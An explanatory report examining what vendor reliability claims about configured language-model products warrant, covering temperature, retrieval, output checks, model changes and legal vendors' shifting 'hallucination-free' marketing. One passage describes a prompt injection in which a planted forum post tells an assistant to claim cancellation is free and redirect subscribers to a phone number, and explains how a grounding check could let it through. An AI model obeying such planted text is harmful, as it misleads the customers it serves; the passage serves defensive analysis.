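# What vendor reliability claims about configured LLM products warrant

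## What a configured language-model product is, and how it goes wrong

A large language model is a program that writes text one word-piece at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, then adds one of them to the text. Businesses usually buy a model as part of a configured product, which also includes chosen settings, standing instructions, a means of fetching documents, and checks on the output. Many chat assistants on company websites are configured products. Vendors of configured products commonly give assurances about reliability, and buyers have to work out how far to rely on each one.

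In an invented but typical case, a regional broadband company buys an assistant to answer its subscribers' questions. The vendor's brochure describes it, in wording close to that of real vendors, as "low temperature, answers only from your documents, sticks to the facts". For documents, the company supplies a price list, its terms of service and about eighty help articles. Under the terms, a subscriber who cancels a 12-month contract early pays £15 for each remaining month, unless they are moving to an address the network does not reach.

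### What the vendor has chosen

The vendor rents the underlying model from a supplier such as OpenAI or Google, and every subscriber's question travels to the supplier's servers and back. Some vendors let the customer choose the model. Chatbase's *Build*, the setup guide for a make-your-own support agent, lists nearly forty models from nine families. Doyle writes in *AI model training and fine-tuning* that customers cannot choose the models for Fin, Intercom's customer-service agent, and that Intercom runs a mixture that includes models it has trained on anonymised Fin conversations.

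The next part is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the subscriber's message. The broadband assistant's prompt includes instructions to answer from the supplied documents and to say when they don't contain the answer. Infobip, a communications company, offers its customers similar sample instructions. The model receives these instructions as text, just as it receives the question, and nothing in the mechanism forces its output to follow them.

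Temperature controls how strongly the model favours its most probable next word-piece by rescaling the probabilities. Near zero, the assistant takes the top candidate almost every time, so the same question tends to get the same answer. At higher settings, it picks less likely candidates more often. Chatbase gives its customers a slider from 0 ("Reserved") to 1 ("Creative"), with 0 as the default. The slider doesn't change which candidate is most probable, so if that candidate is the wrong fee, a low temperature produces the wrong fee consistently. Drawing on industrial experience at the heating and cooling manufacturer Trane Technologies, Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) write in *Toward Epistemic Stability* that a lower temperature can reduce variation between runs but cannot prevent errors that come from missing, outdated or wrong associations inside the model. They left temperature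 out of their list of methods for reducing such errors.

On some recent models, the temperature setting does nothing. Google has deprecated temperature for Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Its service ignores any value a developer sends, and future models will return an error. Chatbase offers both models. If Chatbase simply passes the value on, a customer who picked one of them and left the slider at 0 would see a low temperature on the screen, but the setting would have no effect on the model.

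Retrieval means fetching documents for the model to answer from. The vendor's software splits the broadband company's documents into passages in advance and indexes each one by a numerical representation of its meaning. When a question arrives, the software finds the passages whose representations are closest to the question's. A second model may reorder them, and the best few go into the main model's input. According to OpenAI, one of Intercom's suppliers, Fin's version has six stages, from search through reranking to generation and a final validation.

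"Your documents" therefore means, at best, the passages that the search found. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a pipeline modelled on those in industry and sorted its errors into sixteen types. Eight of these arise before the language model generates any text. In one example, a user asked which platform a travel firm had introduced in April 2019, and the system replied that this was not specified. It had found the right document, but the software had cut the passage just after the sentence that held the answer.

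Vendors may add a setting meant to keep the model to the supplied text. Microsoft's *Add knowledge to an agent*, a training unit for its agent-building service Copilot Studio, advises customers to turn off the General Knowledge setting if the agent should answer only from information they have provided.

The last part is a check on the output. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes one that businesses can rent from Amazon's cloud division. The check scores each draft answer for support in the retrieved text and for relevance to the question, and the customer sets a threshold for each score between 0 and 0.99. With both thresholds at 0.7, the check blocks any answer that scores lower on either. A higher threshold catches more unsupported answers, but AWS does not allow a threshold of 1 because it would block everything. In one AWS example, a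 bank's documents give 23.99% as the charge for late credit-card payments. An answer that calls 23.99% the card's "transaction charge" is relevant but unsupported.

The check has two limits that would matter to the broadband company. It compares an answer only with the source, so if the source is last year's price list, an answer that matches it passes even if prices have since changed. The default version also does not support conversational use, which a customer-service assistant needs, so the company would have to select a different tier.

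How much of this a customer can see or change varies by vendor. The broadband company can edit its documents and the assistant's tone and can see the temperature, but it cannot read the vendor's system prompt or find out the threshold on the output check. Chatbase exposes more, letting customers write the instructions themselves and send one message to several configurations side by side. AWS's *Customize Connect AI agents* explains that customers of Amazon's call-centre service can also edit both prompts and guardrails. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent explained*, Fin's customers control its content, written guidance and tone, and can inspect which sources and settings shaped an answer. AWS uses "guardrail" to mean a filter that screens responses, whereas Chatbase uses it for rules that the customer writes next to the instructions.

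### Changes after the purchase

The configuration the broadband company tried out in March may not be the one its subscribers use in September. The vendor can rewrite the system prompt or swap the model, and the model's supplier can alter or withdraw it. Microsoft periodically upgrades the default model in Copilot Studio, and agents use that default whenever the customer's chosen model is unavailable. When GPT-4.1 replaced GPT-4o as the default in October 2025, Microsoft let customers keep the old model for 30 days if they turned on an option to do so.

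OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns arise, but a preview model may get only two weeks. Its published schedule includes some shorter notice periods for retirements. For example, it gave notice on 14 October 2026 that GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027. OpenAI advises customers to test representative requests on both the old and new models before switching.

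Other changes come without an announcement, because a model's name need not identify one fixed model. *Silent Updates* (2026), a study of nine providers, found that all nine offered dated or versioned names, but only two published a central list of which dated version each general name currently pointed to. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" while it moved the model behind it through several versions. Even a dated name may not guarantee fixed behaviour. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) argues that a provider's ordinary operations can change behaviour under the same name, without a model swap or ill intent.

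Outsiders can sometimes detect such shifts. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a study that queried 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) every hour for more than four months and checked for changes in the probabilities they returned. The researchers identified 37 suspected changes at 29 of the endpoints. These remain unconfirmed because the evidence is statistical, and two of the providers the researchers contacted, Lambda and Nebius AI, declined to give details.

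An upgrade can also raise average performance while making particular tasks worse. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites earlier work by Echterhoff and colleagues on these "negative flips". The broadband assistant might answer subscribers' questions better overall but start getting the cancellation clause wrong.

### How the assistant goes wrong

A misreading occurs when the model receives the right passage but misstates it in the answer. For example, a subscriber with four months left asks what it costs to leave, and the assistant replies "£15". The terms charge £15 for each remaining month, so the correct answer is £60. Small words and comparisons are often the suspected cause. *R2VC* (2026), a paper on automated fact-checking, proposes error categories that include misread qualifiers, such as "not", "only" and "never", and faulty comparisons of numbers and dates. Leung and colleagues record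 an answer that placed December 2021 before October 2021.

An invention is an answer that the documents do not contain. For example, a subscriber asks about a student discount, which no document mentions, and the assistant offers 10% off. "No, we have no student discount" would also be an invention, although it sounds more cautious, because the documents do not contain that answer either. Leung and colleagues report that their own system, when asked how much a company had raised in December 2018, replied that it had raised nothing, although the documents contained no information either way. The fabrication rate is the share of such unanswerable questions that receive an invented answer. It excludes inventions on questions that the documents do answer. For example, the same system said that a patient had a history of Parkinson's disease, although the hospital record described him as generally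 healthy before his symptoms began.

A wrong citation attaches a real source to a statement that the source does not support. For example, the assistant tells a subscriber that engineers visit on Sundays and links to a real help article about booking a visit, but the article lists no days. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) has a category for this error in its list of failures by AI agents doing accounting work. The link probably makes the error harder to catch, since a reader who recognises the title may not open the article.

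Omissions are harder to spot in a log of answers. Suppose a subscriber writes that she is moving to a village outside the network and asks about leaving early. The assistant replies that she will pay £15 for each remaining month. The reply states the fee in the terms correctly but leaves out the exception for customers who move outside the network, under which she owes nothing. *Analyzing Quality-Latency-Resource Trade-offs in a Technical Documentation RAG Assistant Using LoRA Adaptation* (2026) treats dropped caveats and conditions as a distinct class of error because even a brief omission can change what an answer means in practice. An output check that looks for unsupported additions could let this reply through, because it adds nothing to the terms.

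Somebody can also make the assistant fail by manipulating the text it reads. Suppose the broadband company lets it search the public customer forum, and a stranger posts a message there instructing any AI assistant to tell subscribers that cancellation is free and to send them to a certain phone number. Retrieval later places that post in the model's input next to an ordinary question, and the model may obey it. Output checks may not catch this. In AWS's service, text that the company marks as a source goes only to the check for support and skips the attack filter, unless the company marks it for both. The check for support would then compare the answer with the planted post and could pass the answer because the two match.

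A wrong answer alone does not show whether the search or the model failed, and the balance differs between products. *Lost in the Request* (2026) studied agents that answer questions from email. In 237 cases, the right message never reached the model. In another 118, the model received the message but still answered wrongly, most often by including unsupported content. In the study of a technical-documentation assistant, by contrast, failed retrieval caused only 19 of the 100 failures that the researchers sorted. A vendor's error figures for one collection of documents are therefore a weak guide to errors on another.

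"Hallucination" is the usual word for many of these failures, but vendors and researchers define it differently. Broadly, it covers output stated as fact that is false or has no support in the given sources. An answer can meet only one of these conditions. If the assistant correctly explains from its training what a router does, but no help article covers routers, the answer is unsupported but true. If it repeats an outdated price from the price list, the answer is false even though a source supports it. A buyer who reads "hallucination-free" needs to know which of these conditions the vendor counted.

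### Ordinary errors and deliberate ones

A factual error is a wrong or unsupported answer that occurs in ordinary use, without anyone trying to cause it. An adversarial error is a failure that someone deliberately causes through what the product reads. The same false sentence about free cancellation could be either, depending on whether someone caused it deliberately.

They call for different evidence. If the vendor tests the assistant on 10,000 typical subscriber questions and finds ten wrong answers, 0.1% is a reasonable estimate of the error rate on similar questions. That figure gives no information about the forum post, whose author can try fifty wordings and keep the one that works. That wording may then work on every subscriber whose question retrieves the post. Leung and colleagues limit their sixteen types to errors that arise within the system and exclude failures caused by adversarial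 inputs.

### Settings, results and warrant

"Low temperature" is a setting claim. It describes how the vendor has configured the product, and checking the settings page may be enough to confirm it. "Sticks to the facts" is a result claim about how often the product is right, but it gives no number and doesn't specify whether the facts are those in the documents or in the world.

A buyer can read "answers only from your documents" as a setting claim, that the vendor has turned off general knowledge and instructed the model accordingly, or as a result claim, that no answer will contain anything from outside the documents. Turning off general knowledge apparently did not secure that result for one Copilot Studio customer, who, according to a Microsoft support article, still got answers that seemed to mix in what the model had learned in training. The article suggests that the setting may not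 have worked as intended, and one customer's experience doesn't show how common the problem is.

A result claim stated as a rate needs a unit. "99% accurate" could mean that 99% of whole answers are right or that 99% of single statements are. If each statement has a 99% chance of being right, a ten-statement answer has about a 90% chance of being entirely right (0.99^10), so roughly one answer in ten contains an error. Freeman and colleagues run the same calculation at 90% per item and get about 35% for ten items. They caution that it assumes independent errors, whereas one early misreading can spoil everything that depends on it.

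A claim's warrant is what the claim and its supporting evidence give a buyer good reason to believe. A claim can be true and still lack warrant. The broadband assistant may err only once in 100,000 answers, but a buyer who has seen only the brochure has no good reason to think so. The slider warrants the belief that the vendor has set the temperature low, though the setting may have no effect on the model. If the company had the assistant answer several hundred real subscriber questions and an employee checked each answer against the terms, it would have warrant for a belief about the ordinary error rate with that configuration and those documents. It would need to test again if either changed.

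## What vendors say about reliability

Real vendors publish phrases much like those in the broadband company's brochure. Their reliability claims fall into five kinds: setting claims, absolute result claims, rates, comparisons and security claims. Many of the examples come from legal research software, because courts publish the errors that lawyers make with it. Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist, has also traced what the software's vendors used to promise, in LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026).

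### Five kinds of claim

In May 2025 the legal publisher LexisNexis (2025) wrote that its assistant, Lexis+ AI, runs on a retrieval platform that "references only authoritative LexisNexis content". This is a setting claim about the model's input.

NetDocuments' *Model Temperature*, a guide from a company that sells document software to law firms, recommends the lowest temperature setting for most legal work. DigitalOcean's *Temperature*, a cloud provider's guide for its customers, says that a lower setting makes a model "deviate less from its data". "Its data" could mean the customer's documents or whatever the model learned in training. A customer who assumes the first reads a claim about a setting as a claim about results, although DigitalOcean goes on to promise only "more consistent and predictable results".

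Vendors commonly made absolute claims about results in 2023. LexisNexis (2023) announced on 25 October that Lexis+ AI was generally available in the United States, with "hallucination-free linked legal citations". In December, CourtAid, a smaller legal vendor, wrote that it was "eliminating the potential for misinformation and hallucination".

Vendors give rates less often. Pieces Technologies, which sells clinical software to hospitals, advertised a rate of severe hallucinations below one in 100,000. Harvey, a legal AI company, published a post and a benchmark on its hallucination rate in October 2024. Serena Wellen, a LexisNexis vice president, wrote of "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", but she reported no count of citations tested, so this is an absolute claim rather than a measured rate.

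A claim that a product is more reliable depends on what it is compared with. In August 2025, OpenAI described GPT-5 as significantly less likely to hallucinate than its earlier models, which it could test. The legal publisher vLex made a much vaguer comparison in February 2025, when it contrasted its assistant, Vincent AI, with "general-purpose AI tools prone to hallucination". A commentary in Fortune (2026) defends that sort of contrast by calling the gap "architectural", arguing that a general-purpose model cannot verify that a case exists and that further training will not change this. This argument is based on how the tools are designed, not on a measured difference. Charlotin, however, counts off-the-shelf models among the tools that have become much better at avoiding invented legal material.

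Security claims mostly concern who can read the customer's data. When LexisNexis launched Lexis+ AI, it advertised "fully encrypted, secure interactions". In December 2025, LexisNexis (2025) wrote that the encrypted environment "ensures enterprise-grade data privacy protections". Encryption can keep outsiders from reading a lawyer's question, but it doesn't protect against adversarial errors, because the model has to receive readable text. A planted instruction like the one on the broadband company's forum would reach the model just as easily over an encrypted connection. In the same release, LexisNexis's chief executive for North America, the UK and Ireland promoted the product's use of "open web insights", and anyone can publish on the open web. LexisNexis may well have defences against planted text, but its encryption claims are not evidence that it does.

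### Low temperature in the suppliers' documentation

Vendors who advertise a low temperature are repeating advice from the companies that supply the models. In a help article still online in August 2026, OpenAI tells developers that for most factual uses, such as data extraction and truthful question answering, "the temperature of 0 is best". A vendor can quote this advice without the sentence before it, in which OpenAI warns that randomness is "not the same as 'truthfulness'".

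Other suppliers give similar advice with different qualifications. In 2025 Anthropic recommended a temperature near 0 for analytical and multiple-choice tasks, but added that even at 0 the results would not be fully deterministic. Cohere, which sells models to businesses, recommends lower temperatures for tasks with a "correct" answer and promises that its models will always give the same output at 0. It also warns that, at high temperatures, a model working with retrieval may fail to use the supplied text correctly. This comes closer than the other suppliers' advice to linking temperature with faithfulness to documents, but Cohere does not guarantee that a low temperature will keep a model faithful to them. Mistral says that no single temperature suits every use, and asks developers to consider whether they always need the same, most accurate response, as they might in healthcare or mathematics.

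A teaching page from the University of New Mexico says the idea that temperature should be low for facts and high for creative writing "is everywhere". Some developers have taken this idea further than the suppliers did. In the OpenAI forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, one complained that a temperature fixed at 1 was useless for anyone wanting "only deterministic answers and no-hallucination".

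Several suppliers have since withdrawn the temperature setting from important models. It no longer has any effect on the two Google models. On Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, developers must leave the temperature at 1.0 or not set it, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* warn that setting a temperature can make requests fail on Claude Haiku 5.5, released on 7 October 2026. The *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many suppliers' models, lists the setting as unsupported and ignored on Claude Opus 4.7. The Chinese supplier Moonshot AI does not let developers change the temperature on Kimi K2.6, though its older moonshot-v1 models had a default of 0.

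OpenAI's reasoning models, which generate intermediate working before they answer, generally don't accept a temperature setting, according to a table that a user posted in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*. GPT-5.2 accepts one if the developer turns reasoning off. Some older models still accept one too. Anthropic's notes from November 2026, for instance, mention requests that set a temperature on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

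A vendor's claim to use a "low temperature" can therefore be literally false. It is false for any assistant that runs entirely on Claude Fable 5, because the only temperature that model permits is the top of the range Anthropic used in 2025. A vendor that has switched models since writing its brochure may be repeating a claim that was true of the old one. A buyer can check by asking for the exact model and mode and looking them up in the supplier's documentation.

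### How legal vendors changed their wording

Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, collects court decisions that deal with AI-generated false material, usually invented cases. By 29 May 2026, it listed 1,502 decisions. Charlotin also offers his own automated reference checker, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

Charlotin's survey began with an apology from a lawyer who had used a drafting tool called Eve. The lawyer told a court that the vendor's staff had given presentations and training sessions, with assurances about "safeguards in place to minimize hallucinations". Charlotin suspected that vendors had once promised hallucination-free products and had later retreated to the motto "trust but verify", so he compared their current web pages with older copies in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of past web pages. He used a 2024 Stanford study that found hallucinations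 in leading legal research tools as the dividing line. He reasoned that, before the study, a marketing team could have believed engineers who said that retrieval had solved the problem, but that this belief was much harder to defend afterwards.

Charlotin's most striking case is LexisNexis, which published Wellen's post in spring 2024 as "How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations". He later found that the title at the same web address said "Trustworthy" instead of "Hallucination-Free", and that the opening paragraph, which had repeated the launch promise, was gone. The address still contained the old words, and the Australian version still had the original title and opening.

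A British version was edited differently. In the original, Wellen recalled that LexisNexis had "raised some eyebrows" by announcing a product "with linked hallucination-free legal citations". In the British version, *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Linked Legal Citations*, Wellen still says the company raised eyebrows, but the quoted announcement reads "with linked legal citations", which is unlikely to have caused that reaction. Charlotin thought LexisNexis had apparently stopped making the hallucination-free claim, but a company page saved in February 2026 still advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations".

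Casetext made a broader promise about its legal assistant, CoCounsel. It wrote that CoCounsel "does not make up facts, or 'hallucinate'", because its controls limited the assistant to reliable sources or to not answering. Casetext was using a setting claim as proof of a result claim. The reasoning fails if the model misreads a reliable source, as the broadband assistant did when it gave £15 as the whole cancellation fee. Thomson Reuters, which bought Casetext in August 2023, wrote of its Westlaw product that "we avoid" hallucinations by relying on trusted content, but in the same piece it told lawyers to check the sources. It later marketed CoCounsel as reducing or minimising hallucinations and asked users to verify everything.

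The smaller or newer vendors varied:

- Until mid-2024, vLex had a passage headed "Safeguarding against hallucination", which said that its data ensured "only real cases and materials" appeared. It then moved to "trust but verify", although the comparison with general-purpose tools came after that change.
- CourtAid's December 2023 post was still online when Charlotin looked, but he did not find the claim repeated in its later marketing. The company had come to his notice because an Australian lawyer in his database had used its product together with ChatGPT.
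- UnlikelyAI put "hallucination-free" first on its landing page in mid-2025, a year after the Stanford study. It later dropped the phrase but, in Charlotin's reading, still implies as much.
- Harvey appears to have avoided the promise. Charlotin found little sign that it had ever offered hallucination-free output, and he praises it for being open about its rate, though he does not give the figure.
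- For Legora, the archive held too few usable snapshots to support a finding.

Charlotin concluded that his suspicion was only partly right. The main vendors had been more cautious than he expected, but most had still overclaimed and then retracted their claims, at least implicitly. eDiscovery Today's *Attorneys Are Blaming Legal AI Technology Vendors for Hallucinations* (2026) reports that by June 2026 he was saying most major vendors no longer promised hallucination-free products. A footnote in his survey links to two exceptions.

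The method has limits, some of which Charlotin states himself. He looked only at written marketing on the web and suspects that sales and training staff were more optimistic in person. He chose the vendors rather than sampling them, and invited readers to suggest others. An archive shows a page only as it was on the days someone captured it, so the survey would miss a claim that appeared and disappeared between captures. The survey is good evidence of what particular companies published, much weaker evidence of why they changed the wording, and no evidence of whether their products' error rates changed at the same time.

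The retreat to vaguer claims also left buyers with less to test. A customer can refute "hallucination-free" by finding one invented case, but no test result could contradict "trustworthy", and "minimises hallucinations" is compatible with one error in a thousand answers or one in five. Harvey is the only vendor in Charlotin's survey that he credits with publishing a rate.

### What LexisNexis promised

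LexisNexis can fairly reply that it never promised hallucination-free answers. In her original post, Wellen wrote that "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free", and that no generative AI tool could be 100% accurate. LexisNexis made the same distinction less openly in its launch announcement. It called the linked citations hallucination-free in the headline and opening paragraph, but wrote only that the product "minimizes the risk" of invented content in general.

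On a narrow reading, the promise is that a linked citation leads to a real document. Ordinary software could nearly guarantee this by looking up each citation in the publisher's database and adding a link only when it finds a match. But the promise would hold even if an answer cited a real case for a proposition the case does not support, or misstated the law without citing anything.

Some readers took the promise more broadly. LawSites (2023), a legal-technology news site, headlined its launch report with a promise of hallucination-free answers to legal questions, though the article quoted the claim about citations correctly. LexisNexis's own text partly supported the broader reading, since Wellen also wrote that the system "ensures the answer contains verifiable facts", which goes well beyond links.

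The distinction between a real citation and a relevant one mattered in *Flowz Digital LLC v. Caroline Dalal et al* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California. The judge searched several times for one case cited in the plaintiff's brief, *Shell Petroleum N.V. v. Republic of Costa Rica*, and could not find it. Two other cited cases existed but seemed to have little to do with the argument. The plaintiff's lawyer said he had cited one of them for a principle about direct and derivative claims, but that case did not address the difference between the two kinds of claim.

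When asked to explain, the lawyer said that he had used Lexis+ AI and pointed to the company's marketing. His response, as quoted by Charlotin, said the product promised "hallucination-free legal citations", which omitted the word "linked" from the company's claim. According to LLRX, he also wrote that he had relied on the platform's "explicit assurance of citation accuracy". The court fined him $3,500 on 30 May 2025, and he had to report the matter to the bar. The same court's *Twist It Up, Inc. v. Annie International, Inc* (2025) confirms the amount of the fine.

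On the narrow reading, the two real but irrelevant cases did not break LexisNexis's promise. The missing case would have broken it only if Lexis+ AI had supplied the citation with a link. The judge's order of 5 May does not establish whether it did, and does not name the tool.

Lawyers' explanations are weak evidence about a product because the lawyers are defending themselves. Bloomberg Government's *Texas Attorney Sanctioned Over AI-Generated Citations in Filing* reports that one lawyer first blamed a Westlaw research tool and later realised that ChatGPT had altered his citations when he pasted in his draft. In another ruling, which Spill reproduces, a court noted that a lawyer who blamed LexisNexis's AI features had not said which features she used or how they had produced any false citation. The *Flowz* response is better evidence of how a customer understood the marketing than of what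 the software did.

### Notices to verify, and the vendors' defence

Vendors' main defence is that users could read the qualifications. Wellen told users to review any citation without a link and wrote that no software could replace a lawyer's judgment. Thomson Reuters told lawyers to treat the output as a starting point. Eve's website presented "Trust but Verify" as a feature. Terms of service contain stronger warnings. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 told users to evaluate output for accuracy and not to rely on it as their sole source of truth, regardless of what its help article recommended for truthful question answering.

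Many people in the legal profession accept this defence. eDiscovery Today blames lawyers who fail to check, and quotes Daniel Linna of Northwestern University's law school, who thinks such errors reveal more about the lawyer than about the platform. The courts in these cases also held the lawyers responsible for what they filed. The lawyer who used Eve also gave the defence some support by saying that the vendor had promised only to "minimize" hallucinations.

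The defence is weaker where the qualification encourages reliance. Wellen asked users to review citations in "the rare instance" where the link was missing. A reader could reasonably infer that linked citations needed no review, especially since she also wrote that the sources behind them "can be relied upon with confidence". A lawyer who followed that advice would have no reason to open a linked case, and so could miss that it was about something else.

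Charlotin found that LexisNexis later added another kind of qualification, a disclaimer placed around mid-2025 on all the posts in its "Legal Insights" section. It stated that the views in "externally authored materials" were not necessarily the company's own. The disclaimer also appeared on the post by Wellen, the company's own vice president.

A more practical problem for buyers is that a notice to verify everything is compatible with any error rate. A firm needs to know whether its lawyers will find one bad citation a week or one a year, because that determines how much checking they must do and whether the product still saves them time. LexisNexis may have had the data to estimate this. In its 2023 launch announcement, it reported that its legal experts had rated hundreds of thousands of sample answers, which it used to tune the model, but it did not report what share the experts had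 marked as wrong.

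## What temperature and instructions can guarantee in principle

A model set to a low temperature can have any error rate, and so can one that comes with a notice to verify everything. For temperature, this follows from the arithmetic that turns the model's scores into a choice of token.

### The temperature formula

At each step the model calculates a score for every candidate word-piece, and the software converts the scores into probabilities. Freeman and colleagues give the standard formula, written here with T for temperature:

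p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of candidate i, and p_i is the probability that the software picks it. T divides every score, so a T below 1 widens the gaps between scores and a T above 1 narrows them. The exponential function, exp, then turns each result into a positive weight, and dividing by the sum of all the weights (Σ_j) makes the probabilities total 1. No term in the formula depends on whether a candidate is true.

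Suppose a subscriber with four months left on her contract asks the broadband assistant what it costs to leave. For simplicity, treat each possible answer as a single word-piece. At T = 1, the model assigns a probability of 60% to "£15", which is wrong, 30% to "£60", which is right, and 10% to "I don't know". Scores of 1.79, 1.10 and 0 would produce these probabilities, because their exponentials are about 6, 3 and 1.

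At T = 0.5 the scores double, which squares the weights to 36, 9 and 1. The wrong answer now has 36/46 of the total, or about 78%. The right answer falls to about 20% and "I don't know" to 2%. At T = 0.25 the wrong answer reaches 94%. As T approaches 0 it approaches 100%, and at exactly 0, where the formula would divide by zero, the software takes the candidate with the highest score. At that setting, the assistant tells every subscriber who sends this question that leaving costs £15. A higher temperature would do slightly better here, giving the right answer a 33% chance at T = 2.

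Real answers contain many word-pieces, and the software applies the formula again for each one. This creates another problem when the same answer can be worded in several ways. Suppose the right answer has three wordings, each starting with a different word-piece that has a 20% chance, while the wrong answer has one wording, whose first word-piece has a 40% chance. The right answer has a 60% chance overall, but at temperature 0 the software picks the most likely first word-piece, which starts the wrong answer.

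### A hundred questions

Low temperature can still raise accuracy. Suppose the company tries the assistant on 100 questions. On 70 of them, the assistant at T = 1 has a 60% chance of giving the right answer, a 30% chance of giving a wrong one and a 10% chance of saying "I don't know". The other 30 are like the cancellation question, where the wrong answer has a 60% chance and the right one 30%. At T = 1 the company can expect 70 × 0.6 + 30 × 0.3 = 51 right answers.

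| Temperature | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 39 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 61 | 37 | 2 |
| 0 | 70 | 30 | 0 |

A vendor with these results could truthfully report that lowering the temperature raised accuracy from 51% to 70%. But the assistant now repeats the same wrong answer to each of the other 30 questions, although at T = 1 it would have got about nine of them right. It also no longer admits ignorance, because "I don't know" was never the most likely answer.

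If the proportions are reversed, so that the right answer leads on only 30 questions, the same change of setting reduces right answers from 39 to 30 and increases wrong ones from 51 to 70. At temperature 0, accuracy equals the share of questions on which the model's top candidate is right. The temperature doesn't affect that share, which could be 99% or zero.

A low temperature also removes a warning sign, disagreement between repeated answers. At T = 1, a subscriber who asks the cancellation question three times has about a 66% chance of seeing the right answer at least once (1 − 0.7³), and she may notice that the answers disagree. Some products could also check for disagreement. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had models answer each of 4,326 short factual questions twice and decline to answer when the two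 responses were inconsistent. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from 28% to 9%, while right answers fell from 71% to 61%. On the cancellation question at T = 1, two answers would differ 54% of the time. If the output at temperature 0 were perfectly repeatable, they would never differ, and "£15" would pass the check.

### Repeatable and correct

Repeatability is valuable apart from accuracy. Freeman and colleagues argue that engineers cannot rely on a system that diagnoses a fault correctly 95% of the time but gives a radically different, wrong explanation when someone repeats the request. A repeatable product is also easier to test, since one trial of a question shows the answer everyone who sends it will get. But they also warn that stability does not guarantee correctness. The assistant that always answers "£15" would be stable even if that figure were wrong.

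Temperature 0 does not guarantee repeatability either. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported a test in which Qwen3-235B, an openly available model, responded 1,000 times at temperature 0 to the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman". It produced 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 word-pieces, up to Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City", both of which are correct.

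The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 was lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server handles several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers, so how busy the server is slightly changes the scores for each request. When two candidates are almost tied, this can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the output may then differ too.

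Thinking Machines Lab found that, given exactly the same batch, the calculation came out the same every time. The main cause of the variation was therefore not that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, which had been a common explanation. Its engineers rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 responses became identical. The new calculations were slower. A test job on a smaller model took 55 seconds instead of 26, or 42 after some optimisation.

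SGLang, open-source software for running models, later reduced the average slowdown to about 34%, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). SGLang's version can also repeat its output at temperatures above 0 if the user fixes the seed, a number that determines the random draws. At T = 1 with a fixed seed, the broadband assistant would give the same answer to every identical request, but the draw would determine whether that answer was "£15" or "£60". Setting the temperature to 0 is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for repeatable output.

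*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics processors can also change a model's responses. In reasoning models, a small rounding difference near the start can change the reasoning that follows and affect accuracy, even when the software always picks the most likely next token. A vendor's test score at temperature 0 may therefore not reproduce exactly on the servers a customer uses. Anthropic's caveat that results at temperature 0 are not fully deterministic fits this evidence. A vendor that promises identical output at temperature 0, as Cohere does, would need to correct for these numerical differences to keep that promise on a busy server.

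Even perfect repeatability applies only to identical input. If a subscriber types "what's the damage if I leave early?" and her neighbour words the same question differently, the model receives different text, and the search may attach different passages to each question. Their answers could differ even though every setting is the same.

### Instructions are input

An instruction is text in the model's input, like the retrieved passages and the question, and it works by changing the scores the model calculates. Suppose the vendor adds "If you are not sure, say you don't know", and this raises the weight of "I don't know" on the cancellation question from 1 to 4, leaving the others at 6 and 3. At T = 1, the chance of "I don't know" rises from 10% to 31%, and the chance of the wrong answer falls from 60% to 46%. At temperature 0, the instruction does not change the answer, because 6 is still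 the largest weight. If it had raised the weight to 7, the assistant would have switched to "I don't know" every time. Nobody can tell from reading the prompt which of these will happen.

Ordinary software can enforce a rule by testing for violations. If the company's booking form accepts only dates in the calendar, a program checks each entry and rejects 31 February. Adding "never guess" to a prompt does not add such a test. An instruction also cannot reduce a candidate's probability to exactly zero at any temperature above 0, because the exponential of any finite score is positive. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that a model which gives every possible text some probability must sometimes state falsehoods, but that these will be rare if their probability is small. A buyer needs to know how small that probability is, and the wording of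 an instruction does not show this.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday. They told the model to answer only if it knew the date, and to give it as day and month. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. Each answer was in the requested format, but the model should not have answered at all. The condition is probably harder to follow than the format, because the model must distinguish a date it has learned from one that is merely plausible.

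Instructions can still change behaviour substantially. In the 2026 experiments, Kalai and colleagues told four leading models what share of a point they would earn for declining to answer, and the models declined more questions as that share rose. But at the two highest shares, 75% and 90%, all four guessed so often that they would have scored better by never answering. Kalai and Vempala also note that models summarising or translating a document sometimes add facts that are not in it, even when told to use only the source.

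Other instructions in the input, such as the planted forum post about free cancellation, can also weaken the effect of the vendor's instructions. Training may teach a model to give the system prompt more weight, but this too only creates a tendency in the scores and does not make the software enforce the vendor's instructions.

### What software can enforce

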